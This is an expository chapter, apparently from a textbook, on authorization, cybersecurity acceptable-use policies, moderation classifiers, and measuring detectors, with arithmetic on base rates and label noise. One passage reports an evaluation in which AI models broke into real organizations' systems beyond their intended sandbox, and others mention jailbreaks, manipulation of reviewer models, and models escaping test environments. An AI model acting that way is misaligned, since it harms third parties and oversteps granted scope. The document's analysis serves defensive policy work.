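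The three tests don't settle whether the Assistant's access was authorized. It passes the literal code test because Amazon's servers accepted its requests, but whether it gained access by deception depends on whether the August 2025 barrier was a gate or merely an obstacle. It fails the terms test if Amazon's terms are the ones that count. On the third test, people's expectations conflict. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that news publishers also sided with Amazon, because they want to keep unauthorized agents away from their articles. But hardly anyone would call a neighbor a hacker for placing an order from a customer's account at the customer's request.

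The two sides largely agree that the customer gave permission and Amazon didn't. They disagree about whose permission is necessary when a customer uses an account on a company's computers, so the predicate "authorized" is contested and better logs would not resolve the disagreement. A solver could check an access policy that requires both permissions or one that requires only the customer's, but someone has to choose between those policies first.

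### The DAO and consent by code

Some people have tried to prevent such disputes by agreeing in advance to treat the code as the final authority. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and transfers cryptocurrency according to the program's rules. In spring 2016, thousands of investors put about $150 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether into The DAO, a smart contract that served as an investment fund with no managers. Under its published terms, the code was authoritative, and no description or other document could add to the obligations in the code.

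Investors could leave the fund and take their share. But the program sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance, so a recipient could request the same share again in between. On June 17, 2016, someone did this repeatedly and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund. A delay built into the code kept them from withdrawing it for several weeks.

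In an anonymous open letter, someone claiming to be the person responsible argued that the transfers were not theft, because they used a feature of the code in accordance with terms that every investor had accepted. The transfers passed the code test, and because the owners had made the code their terms, the transfers arguably passed the terms test as well. They failed only the expectations test, since no investor had expected that one member could collect the same share many times.

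Most of Ethereum's users treated the transfers as theft. On July 20 they adopted a changed version of the ledger that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, partly because they had joined a system in which transactions were supposed to be irreversible. They kept the unchanged ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, so the two ledgers record different owners for the ether.

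The minority had a good argument about predictability, since a rule that people set aside when they dislike the result isn't much of a rule. The letter's argument about consent is weaker. People can agree to let a program handle their money without agreeing to everything it might do because of a mistake none of them knew about. Suppose a shopkeeper labels a vending machine "Whatever comes out is yours". A customer who gets two chocolate bars by luck can reasonably keep both, but someone who finds a way to empty the machine with one coin would have trouble convincing anyone that the shopkeeper had agreed to that.

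The investors could have reduced the risk with a specification separate from the code. For example:

*after any sequence of requests, the total paid to member m is at most the share that m is entitled to withdraw*

This line doesn't mention theft or consent, and proving that the code satisfied it would have ruled out the repeated withdrawals. If the code is its own specification, whatever the program does is correct by definition, so there is nothing to check it against.

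### The same action against two machines

Authorization also depends on which machine someone acts on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which the company's AI models had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The machines were supposed to be in a sealed test environment run by Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access.

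Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, the models entered real systems belonging to three organizations. Four of the six runs involved one organization, whose web domain had the same name as the fictional company the models were supposed to attack.

The model was authorized to break into the practice machine because the machine's owner had set it up for that purpose. It had the same instructions and goal when it broke into the real company's machine, but that break-in was unauthorized because the company hadn't agreed to it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have consented on the company's behalf. What the models had been told may affect how much blame anyone deserves, but not whether the company had agreed.

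The target's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is a real machine or part of a test because, as Anthropic points out, test environments often contain realistic details. The prompt also set no limits on where to search. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

### What a written authorization should name

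Companies that hire people to attack their systems write down the scope before the work starts. This practice also suits audits, outside contractors and AI agents. The written scope should name five things.

Permission must come from someone entitled to grant it for the systems concerned. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test several courthouses, and two of its employees entered one at night. Sheriff's deputies arrested them even though they had a letter of authorization. County officials argued that the building belonged to the county, so the state could not give permission to break into it. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Similarly, a company that rents its servers may need the hosting provider's agreement to have them tested.

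The document should name the firm and the people it authorizes, and state whether they may pass the work to subcontractors or AI agents. If they may use AI agents, it should also name who is responsible for what the agents do.

The document authorizing a test should list the systems it covers by exact address, which is safer than using a company's name because two companies can share one. It should put every other system out of scope and require a tester who reaches one to stop and call a named person.

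A document that authorizes access should state the purpose and list the acceptable actions, with limits on quantity, because a purpose such as "find outdated software" doesn't determine which actions are acceptable. For example, a company might find a hundred test e-mails useful but never agree to five million.

The document needs a start date, an end date and a way to withdraw permission early. A withdrawal should state whether the person must stop all access or only a particular activity, a distinction that mattered in *Power Ventures* and *Van Buren*.

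An invented example for a port scan could read:

> Maria Lund, head of IT at Northfield Foods, permits Ivo Petrov and Dana Reed of Harbor Audit to scan the 40 addresses listed below, from Harbor's own address, to find outdated services. They may send at most 50 requests per second and may not try any password. They may use scanning software but may not give the work to an AI agent or another firm. Permission runs from 8 p.m. on March 3 to 6 a.m. on March 5, or until Lund withdraws it by phone. They must stop and call Lund if they reach any other system.

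The company can turn much of this into an access policy. A firewall can enforce the addresses, the times and the request limit, and a solver can check that the firewall's rules match them. The firewall can't confirm that Lund had the right to sign, or that Petrov is looking for outdated services to help Northfield rather than to sell a list of them.

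## Writing and applying rules against harmful use

A letter of authorization can name two testers and 40 addresses because its author knows who will do the work and on which machines. A company that rents computers or AI models to millions of customers doesn't know this, so it publishes *acceptable-use rules*, which are written limits on what customers may do with the service. The company then has to use its staff and software to decide who has broken the rules.

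### Three current policies

AWS (2021) covers break-ins and sabotage in a single clause, which forbids customers to "violate the security, integrity, or availability" of any user, network, computer, program or device. An early Anthropic policy contained the same sentence, but the company has since replaced it with a list of acts. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that AI models could now carry out tasks on their own, which created new risks of malware and large-scale attacks.

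The list in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has eight clauses. Six apply only when authorization is missing, and the other two concern malicious code and attacks that flood a system until nobody can use it (denial of service). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are closer to the AWS approach. They ban the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity.

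| Rule | What a program could check | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: violating a system's security, integrity or availability | Whether a server stopped responding | Whether the customer caused it, and whether that counts as a violation |
| Anthropic: finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorization | Whether the customer asked the model to look for flaws | Who owns the system and whether they agreed |
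| Anthropic: creating automated tools to compromise many systems "at scale" without authorization | How many addresses the tool contacts | What the tool is for, and how many systems make a "scale" |
| Anthropic: creating or distributing malicious code | Whether a file matches a known sample | Whether new code is malicious |
| Anthropic: conducting denial-of-service attacks or developing tools for them | How many requests arrive per second | Whether they are an attack or a test |
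| OpenAI: malicious or abusive cyber activity | Nothing until somebody lists the activities | Which activities belong on the list |

The AWS clause doesn't mention permission, so read literally, it forbids a hired tester from crashing a client's server even if the client asked for it. Anthropic avoids this by exempting security research and testing on the customer's own systems, with the owner's authorization, or within a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. But most of Anthropic's list then depends on the word "authorized", so any dispute about what that word means affects what the list forbids.

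A list gives customers more guidance than a general clause, but it can omit an act that nobody thought of. Anthropic's policy also has a catch-all that bans violating any applicable law. AWS's policy is flexible in a different way, because AWS may consider a customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including any procedures for catching misuse, when deciding whether the customer has broken the rules. For example, two web hosting firms that rent servers from AWS might each have a client who sends out the same attack. AWS could reasonably reach different verdicts if one firm removed the attacker within an hour and the other ignored the complaints.

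### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart wondered about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Hart thought better drafting couldn't remove it completely, because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances and haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered.

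Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a case from the core. Local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that readers have to consider a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

"Denial-of-service attack" has the same problem. Someone who floods a hospital's website to extort money is clearly carrying one out. But an online shop's owner might also flood the shop's own website in November to see whether it can handle Christmas shoppers. The traffic may be the same, and it may well take the site down. Anthropic's policy exempts testing on one's own systems, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out the rules for approved security professionals, prohibits everyone in the program from carrying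 out denial-of-service attacks. Whether the shop owner's flood is allowed therefore depends on whether it counts as a test or an attack.

All the relevant facts are known here, and the people involved may agree about values. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic has considered the case. Once somebody decides it and adds the decision to the rule, reviewers can treat all such floods alike.

### Applying the rules to millions of requests

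A provider can search requests for forbidden words, train a classifier on labeled examples, have a language model apply the written policy, or pass requests to a human reviewer.

A keyword rule blocks any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but it ignores meaning. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity. A list of hacking terms that included "payload" would also block harmless text, since the word can mean the harmful part of a virus or the data in any web message. An attacker can avoid the list by describing the same act in other words. The error rate depends so heavily on the list and the traffic that one system's rate is little help in predicting another's.

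A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labeled. It scores each new request, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers published results for classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, while the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Harmful requests are harder to tell from innocent ones in cybersecurity, because programmers ask about software flaws every day, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce nerve gas.

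One typical failure is a classifier that reacts to the subject rather than the purpose. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Anthropic's safeguards cut off an answer during a work session. A weaker model took over, with a notice that the safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work". According to van de Meer, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that users didn't write can set them off. Someone investigating a break-in is especially likely to trigger them, because the log files contain the intruder's commands.

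### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, judges text against a written policy that the provider gives it along with the text. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs a label, and the provider can read the reasoning. The provider can change a rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier trained on examples has to be retrained. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this method for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where having an explanation for the label matters more than speed.

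OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. These figures are low partly because OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 93% of the time would get all ten right in only about 48% of cases. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy per policy. The comparison with other models is more informative. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% with reasoning switched on, and an internal model OpenAI built for this task scored 52.2%.

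The larger version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public sets of harmful and harmless text. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, and 100% means no errors. Neither set was designed to test cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a model that reads the policy. Reading the policy for every message also takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts its internal model should examine. It also says the model's written reasoning can include invented content, even wording that isn't in the policy, so an auditor can't rely on it to explain why the model chose a label.

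Users may also be able to manipulate the models. OpenAI tested whether a user could make them output "access granted" against their instructions. The larger version scored 72.8% for resisting this and the smaller one 51.2%. The models were acting as chatbots in these tests, a use that OpenAI advises against. But a person whose request is under review could also add a sentence addressed to the reviewing model. A keyword rule can't be manipulated this way because it has no instructions to override.

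Human reviewers can ask a colleague, look up a company or telephone the customer, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's review teams misapplied the company's own rules in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. Reviewers of cybersecurity requests can also go wrong because the fact that decides the case may not be in the conversation.

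### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request to fix the flaws, and a thief with a stolen copy of the code might send it to exploit them. Such a request is *dual-use*, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. The word "my" doesn't establish who owns the code, since anyone can type it. If the record contains only the text, the two requests are identical, and no keyword list, classifier or reviewer can tell them apart.

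OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows a more dangerous request, for a program that bypasses a Mac's password storage and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief could use them to take over accounts. A security tester could use the same program to show a client what somebody could steal from an unlocked laptop. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved customers can use, answered it.

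On a set of such advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual surrounding filters, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. These percentages measure how often a model completes requests, not whether it should. A model that completed every request from criminals would also score 100%, so whether 95.0% is a good result depends on who sends the requests.

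Providers' caution also affects people who are following the rules. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in the developer's own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's policy expressly allows such research and states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". In effect, the classifiers enforce a stricter rule than the written policy. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download.

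This is one person's experience, but it fits the company's own description. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", because the same abilities can help both attackers and defenders. Its help page is more reassuring and says customers can review code and fix known problems without special access.

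### Checking who is asking

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began verifying customers' identities and relaxing safeguards for those they approved. OpenAI started a pilot of its program, now called Daybreak, in February. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to its most powerful model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic widened its own program in October.

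| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as analyzing malware | Blue, for individuals and organizations | Defense Access, for individuals and organizations |
| Authorized attacks, such as penetration tests | Red, for organizations, with a few exceptions | Red Team Access, for organizations, up to 75 users |
| Authorized attacks on power grids and similar systems | No separate level | Specialized Access, for organizations, up to 25 users |
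| Work for outside customers | Not allowed, except through a partner program | Needs separate approval |

OpenAI's check on an individual includes a government ID and the kind of screening that banks give new customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant also needs a paid account and a physical security key, a small device that protects the account if someone steals the password. Anthropic requires a photo ID and may ask for a live selfie.

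The higher levels require evidence of professional work. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. It also requires members of the program to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so it can look for misuse.

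These checks examine the account instead of the request. A computer can look up whether an account has Red Team Access, but not whether the customer wants to protect anyone. The two programs' rules for approved customers still use words that require judgment. OpenAI makes these customers agree not to carry out dual-use activities "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester who has a valid contract but plans to sell the results therefore breaks the rule because of intent alone.

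Anthropic has a narrower ban on "any request with stated malicious intent". A reviewer can apply this rule by reading the request, which makes it much easier to enforce, but it covers only attackers who state their intent.

### Who is left out and who gets in

SANS, which trains security staff, points out that almost all defenders are outside the trusted-access programs. If a provider's safeguards also block people investigating a break-in, attackers gain from the delay. SANS suggests that defenders run a capable model on infrastructure they control. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that vetting and safeguards are hindering legitimate researchers.

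Independent researchers complain that they can apply for only the lowest level of either program, however skilled they are. OpenAI's lowest level doesn't relax the safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. That requires the Red level. A new two-person testing firm must wait a year before it can meet Anthropic's conditions for small firms. The wait makes fraud harder, since a criminal can register a company in an afternoon, but it also holds up honest newcomers.

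The companies have partly eased the exclusion. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Customers outside the programs can also hire an approved firm, although OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says the firm can't pass on access to the model itself.

The opposite worry is that the wrong people will be approved. Attackers have posed as defenders to get help from AI models, and they can do the same on an application form. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to give accurate information about themselves and their work, but says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A passport shows who someone is, but a person with a genuine passport and certificate may still attack a former employer. Intruders may also take over approved accounts, so both companies require stronger login security.

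Verification is still worth having. It makes lying riskier, because the provider knows whom to report, and it gives reviewers facts that no classifier could extract from the request. It works best for activities that few people need to do. Every programmer should look for flaws in their own code, so excluding unverified users from that activity does much more harm. An attacker who is turned away can also switch to an open model as easily as Cornelißen's developer did.

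SANS warns that a model with relaxed safeguards can break out of its test environment even when the organization running it is trustworthy, a danger that no admission check addresses.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out how clear a rule is, a provider can have two reviewers apply it independently to the same requests. Suppose Asha and Ben each review 100 requests:

| | Ben blocks | Ben allows |
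|---|---|---|
| **Asha blocks** | 20 | 10 |
| **Asha allows** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 requests, so their observed agreement is 0.80, but they would agree on some requests by chance. Each blocks 30 requests. If they each chose those 30 at random, they would both block a given request with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both allow it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

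*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two reviewers get from chance toward perfect agreement:

*κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52*

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Asha and Ben have covered about half the distance.

Kappa matters most when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 requests. Both block one, both allow 95, and each blocks two that the other allows. They agree 96% of the time, but because each blocks only three requests, chance alone would produce about 94% agreement. Their kappa is only about 0.31, and they agree on just one of the five requests that either of them blocked.

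Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. Two reviewers who believe that every port scan is an attack will both mislabel the auditor's scan.

### Why reviewers disagree

In published datasets of harmful requests, reviewers agree only moderately on what is harmful. In *WildGuard*, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label conversations with AI models and measured their agreement with a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. Kappa was 0.55 for whether a request was harmful, 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful, and 0.72 for whether the model had refused to answer. The same reviewers labeled the same conversations, so agreement on refusals was probably higher because recognizing a refusal takes less judgment than deciding whether something is harmful.

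Low agreement can result from an unclear rule or from different values. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group gave personal opinions on whether each post was hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but received no criteria, and their kappa was 0.15. The third group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78.

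The guidelines gave the third group a common rule that its members could apply whether or not they liked it. The guidelines can't have changed people's values during one labeling task, and therefore much of the second group's disagreement came from not having a common rule. Differences in values still matter, because somebody had to choose what went into the guidelines, and people with other values would have chosen differently.

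Homan and colleagues (2023) found signs of such differences in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, which analyzed 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The ratings varied with combinations of the raters' ethnicity, gender and age. A company that averages the ratings or goes by the majority is choosing whose view counts, even if unintentionally.

AI reviewers also disagree about how to interpret vague rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed two remedies from law: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the interpreter how to read them. Both made a panel of interpreters more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Consistency helps customers know what a rule allows, but it doesn't make the rule a good one.

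Reviewers may also disagree about a cybersecurity request because they imagine different senders. Asha may picture a student working on an exercise while Ben pictures a thief. Giving both of them the missing facts, such as a signed authorization, would settle these disputes, and a more detailed rule would settle others. Any disagreements that remain probably come from different values, and someone has to choose between those values.

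Reviewers can record only plain facts and let a program derive the verdict, much as in the procedure for labeling network traffic, but this can produce stricter verdicts than direct judgment. *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. One group of people noted features of pictures or texts, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, and the researchers applied a rule to the answers, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether each item broke it. Applying the rule to the recorded features produced more violations. People who know what a verdict is for apparently make allowances that they leave out of a description.

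A team can still record facts separately, but it should also ask reviewers to judge a sample directly and compare their verdicts with those derived from the facts. If the derived verdicts are harsher, the rule probably lacks an exception that reviewers take for granted.

### Translating a written policy into logic

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's written policy into logic and uses it to check what a chatbot tells people. It works in four steps:

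1. The company uploads a document, such as its rules on parental leave. A language model extracts variables, such as the length of an employee's service, and writes logical rules that connect them.
2. Someone who knows the policy reviews the rules and tries them on sample questions and answers.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate both the question and the answer into statements about the variables. If the translations differ too much, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.
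4. A solver, the kind of program that checks access policies, determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or could be true or false depending on facts that nobody has supplied.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) describes a system of this type and reports soundness above 99%. When the system declares a statement valid, the benchmark's reference label almost never contradicts it. A system can raise its soundness by giving no verdict in doubtful cases, so the figure doesn't show how many correct answers it confirms.

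The reference labels also take the policy and the stated facts as given. If a customer writes that a server's owner has agreed to a test, the translation sets *authorized = true* and the solver works from that value, so its conclusion may be logically valid even if the customer lied.

Translation can reveal ambiguities that readers miss. Anthropic's exemption covers security testing "on systems you own or operate, with the authorization of the system owner," or within a bug bounty program, provided that the activity is lawful. The second comma leaves two ways to read the sentence. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", they are:

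*Reading 1: exempt = (own ∨ operate ∨ authorized ∨ bounty) ∧ lawful*

*Reading 2: exempt = (((own ∨ operate) ∧ authorized) ∨ bounty) ∧ lawful*

A solver can search for cases where the readings give different results. In one such case, a company hires a tester to attack its servers. The tester neither owns nor operates the servers but has the owner's authorization, so only the first reading exempts the test. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended the second reading, because it offers penetration testing firms special access for this work.

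The solver would also find the case of an administrator who operates an employer's server and attacks it without asking anyone. Under the first reading, the attack is exempt if it is lawful. Anthropic may not want that result either, and the word "lawful" doesn't clearly prevent it, because the US Supreme Court has left open whether a staff policy can limit an employee's access under the hacking law. The solver can produce the case, but somebody at Anthropic would have to decide whether the exemption should cover it.

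### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Programmers can turn even a numerical rule into code in different ways. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the recorded speed of a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer independently wrote a program to issue tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

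The programmers all had the same data, and "faster than the limit" is a precise test. But they still had to decide questions that the speed limits left open, such as whether to tolerate a brief excess and whether to count ten minutes of speeding as one offense or hundreds. One group worked from a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed. Their programs differed less, but still didn't all produce the same results.

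The letter that lets two testers scan Northfield Foods has the same weakness. It allows "at most 50 requests per second". If the testers send 80 requests in one second and 20 in the next, a firewall that counts each second separately would report a violation, but one that averages over a minute might not. If they send 40 requests in the last half of one second and 40 in the first half of the next, the firewall that counts each second separately would report no violation, but one that checks every possible one-second interval would count 80. Northfield could settle this by adding both examples to the letter and saying whether each one breaks the limit.

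## Measuring a detector and stating what a guarantee covers

Once a company has decided what counts as an attack, it can measure how often a detector agrees with that decision. *Recall* is the share of attacks the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal events it flags, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are attacks. The people who answer alarms mostly notice precision, which depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all events that are attacks.

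### How many alarms are real

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from attacks. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

- Real alarms: 90% of 20 = 18
- False alarms: 0.1% of 999,980 ≈ 1,000

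The staff get about 1,018 alarms a day, of which 18 are real, so precision is about 1.8%. For a base rate b, a recall t and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is

*precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)*

Raising recall to 100% would add only two real alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would remove about 990 false alarms and raise precision to 64%. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate that low for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

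Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is useless here because a detector that never raises an alarm scores higher than this one. It would be wrong about only 20 records, making it 99.998% accurate, while this detector is wrong about 1,002 and is 99.9% accurate.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Attackers can benefit from this, and Axelsson mentions old advice to tackle a burglar alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

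A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. If the detector groups every ten related records into one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, and a rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. Precision is still about 2%, because the true alarms also fall to about two, but one person might be able to review all 102.

A detector's precision is usually higher on a test set than on a real network, because attacks make up a far larger share of the test set. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors on 40,000 normal flows and 14,642 attack flows from a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.7% on that mixture, but 1.8% in Axelsson's office. An evaluator should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate, and use them to calculate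 precision at the base rate of the network where the detector will be used.

### Scoring a perfect detector against wrong labels

The calculation so far assumes the labels are right. Suppose a test set has 10,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. The labelers miss 10% of the attacks and label 1% of the normal events as attacks. A perfect detector flags only the 100 attacks.

| | Labeled attack | Labeled normal | Total |
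|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, all flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal events, none flagged | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 100 events, and 90 of them have an attack label, so its measured precision is 90%. It flags 90 of the 189 events with an attack label, so its measured recall is about 48%. The evaluator would conclude that the detector misses about half of all attacks, even though it is perfect.

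Only 109 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, a label noise of 1.1%. They lower measured recall so much because the labelers have the same base-rate problem as a detector. Normal events are so common that the 1% the labelers mistake for attacks (99 events) outnumber the 90 attacks they label correctly, so their precision is low. A perfect detector's measured recall equals that precision.

A second detector that copied all the labelers' mistakes would score 100% on both measures. It would rank above the perfect detector, even though it misses ten attacks and raises 99 false alarms. This can easily happen when the same tool labels both the training data and the test data.

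The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect X-ray reader and scored it against labels from a language model. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labeler wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, the reader's measured recall fell to about 53%. (The abstract attributes this figure to a labeler that wrongly marks 5%, but that would give 69%.) When the disease was rare, reducing the labeler's false positives helped much more than reducing the cases it missed.

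An evaluator who knows the labelers' error rates can correct the total number of attacks. If the labelers recognize a share s of the attacks and mislabel a share a of the normal events, and m is the share of all events that they label as attacks, then

*base rate = (m − a) / (s − a)*

In the example, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.01, the correct 1%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same formula for people who check an AI model's answers. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. To use it, the evaluator must estimate s and a, which requires having better-informed people relabel a sample. If those people disagree about what an attack is, the error rates have no single correct value.

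Pinterest uses this correction when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model labels a sample every day. If one view in a thousand violates a policy and the model wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand, about half of the views it flags are false positives. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when false positives could account for about a tenth of it. Its experts find that the false positives are mostly borderline content, so the error rate depends partly on where Pinterest drew the line.

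### What corrected labels did to published scores

Lanvin and colleagues found that correcting the errors in CIC-IDS-2017 significantly changed the measured performance of intrusion detectors. A larger study examined programs that search source code for security flaws. Researchers usually train and test these programs on datasets that label a function (a named block of code) as vulnerable if a security patch changed it. But the same patch may also have changed harmless functions.

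In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had AI agents re-examine all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three datasets. For each one, an agent rebuilt the old program, tried to trigger a flaw in the function, and reran any successful attack on the patched version. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. They could not decide 22.3% and failed to test the remaining 1.5%. In BigVul, one of the three datasets, they rejected 43.4% of the labels.

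Zhang and Chen then used the corrected labels to rescore five detectors that had been trained on the original ones, without retraining them. The table gives the detectors' BigVul F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% |
| DeepDFA | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| ReVeal | 33.4% | 22.3% |
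| Devign | 27.0% | 23.0% |

LineVul's recall hardly changed, but its precision fell from 91% to 47%. It had apparently learned to recognize functions that patches change, whether or not the functions contained a flaw.

DeepDFA moved from third place to first, though the corrected labels may not be the only reason. Zhang and Chen chose new alarm thresholds for DeepDFA, ReVeal and Devign to suit those labels, but not for CodeT5 and LineVul. They also left the undecided functions out of the corrected test. They kept every threshold on another dataset, DiverseVul, and there all five scores fell and the order stayed the same.

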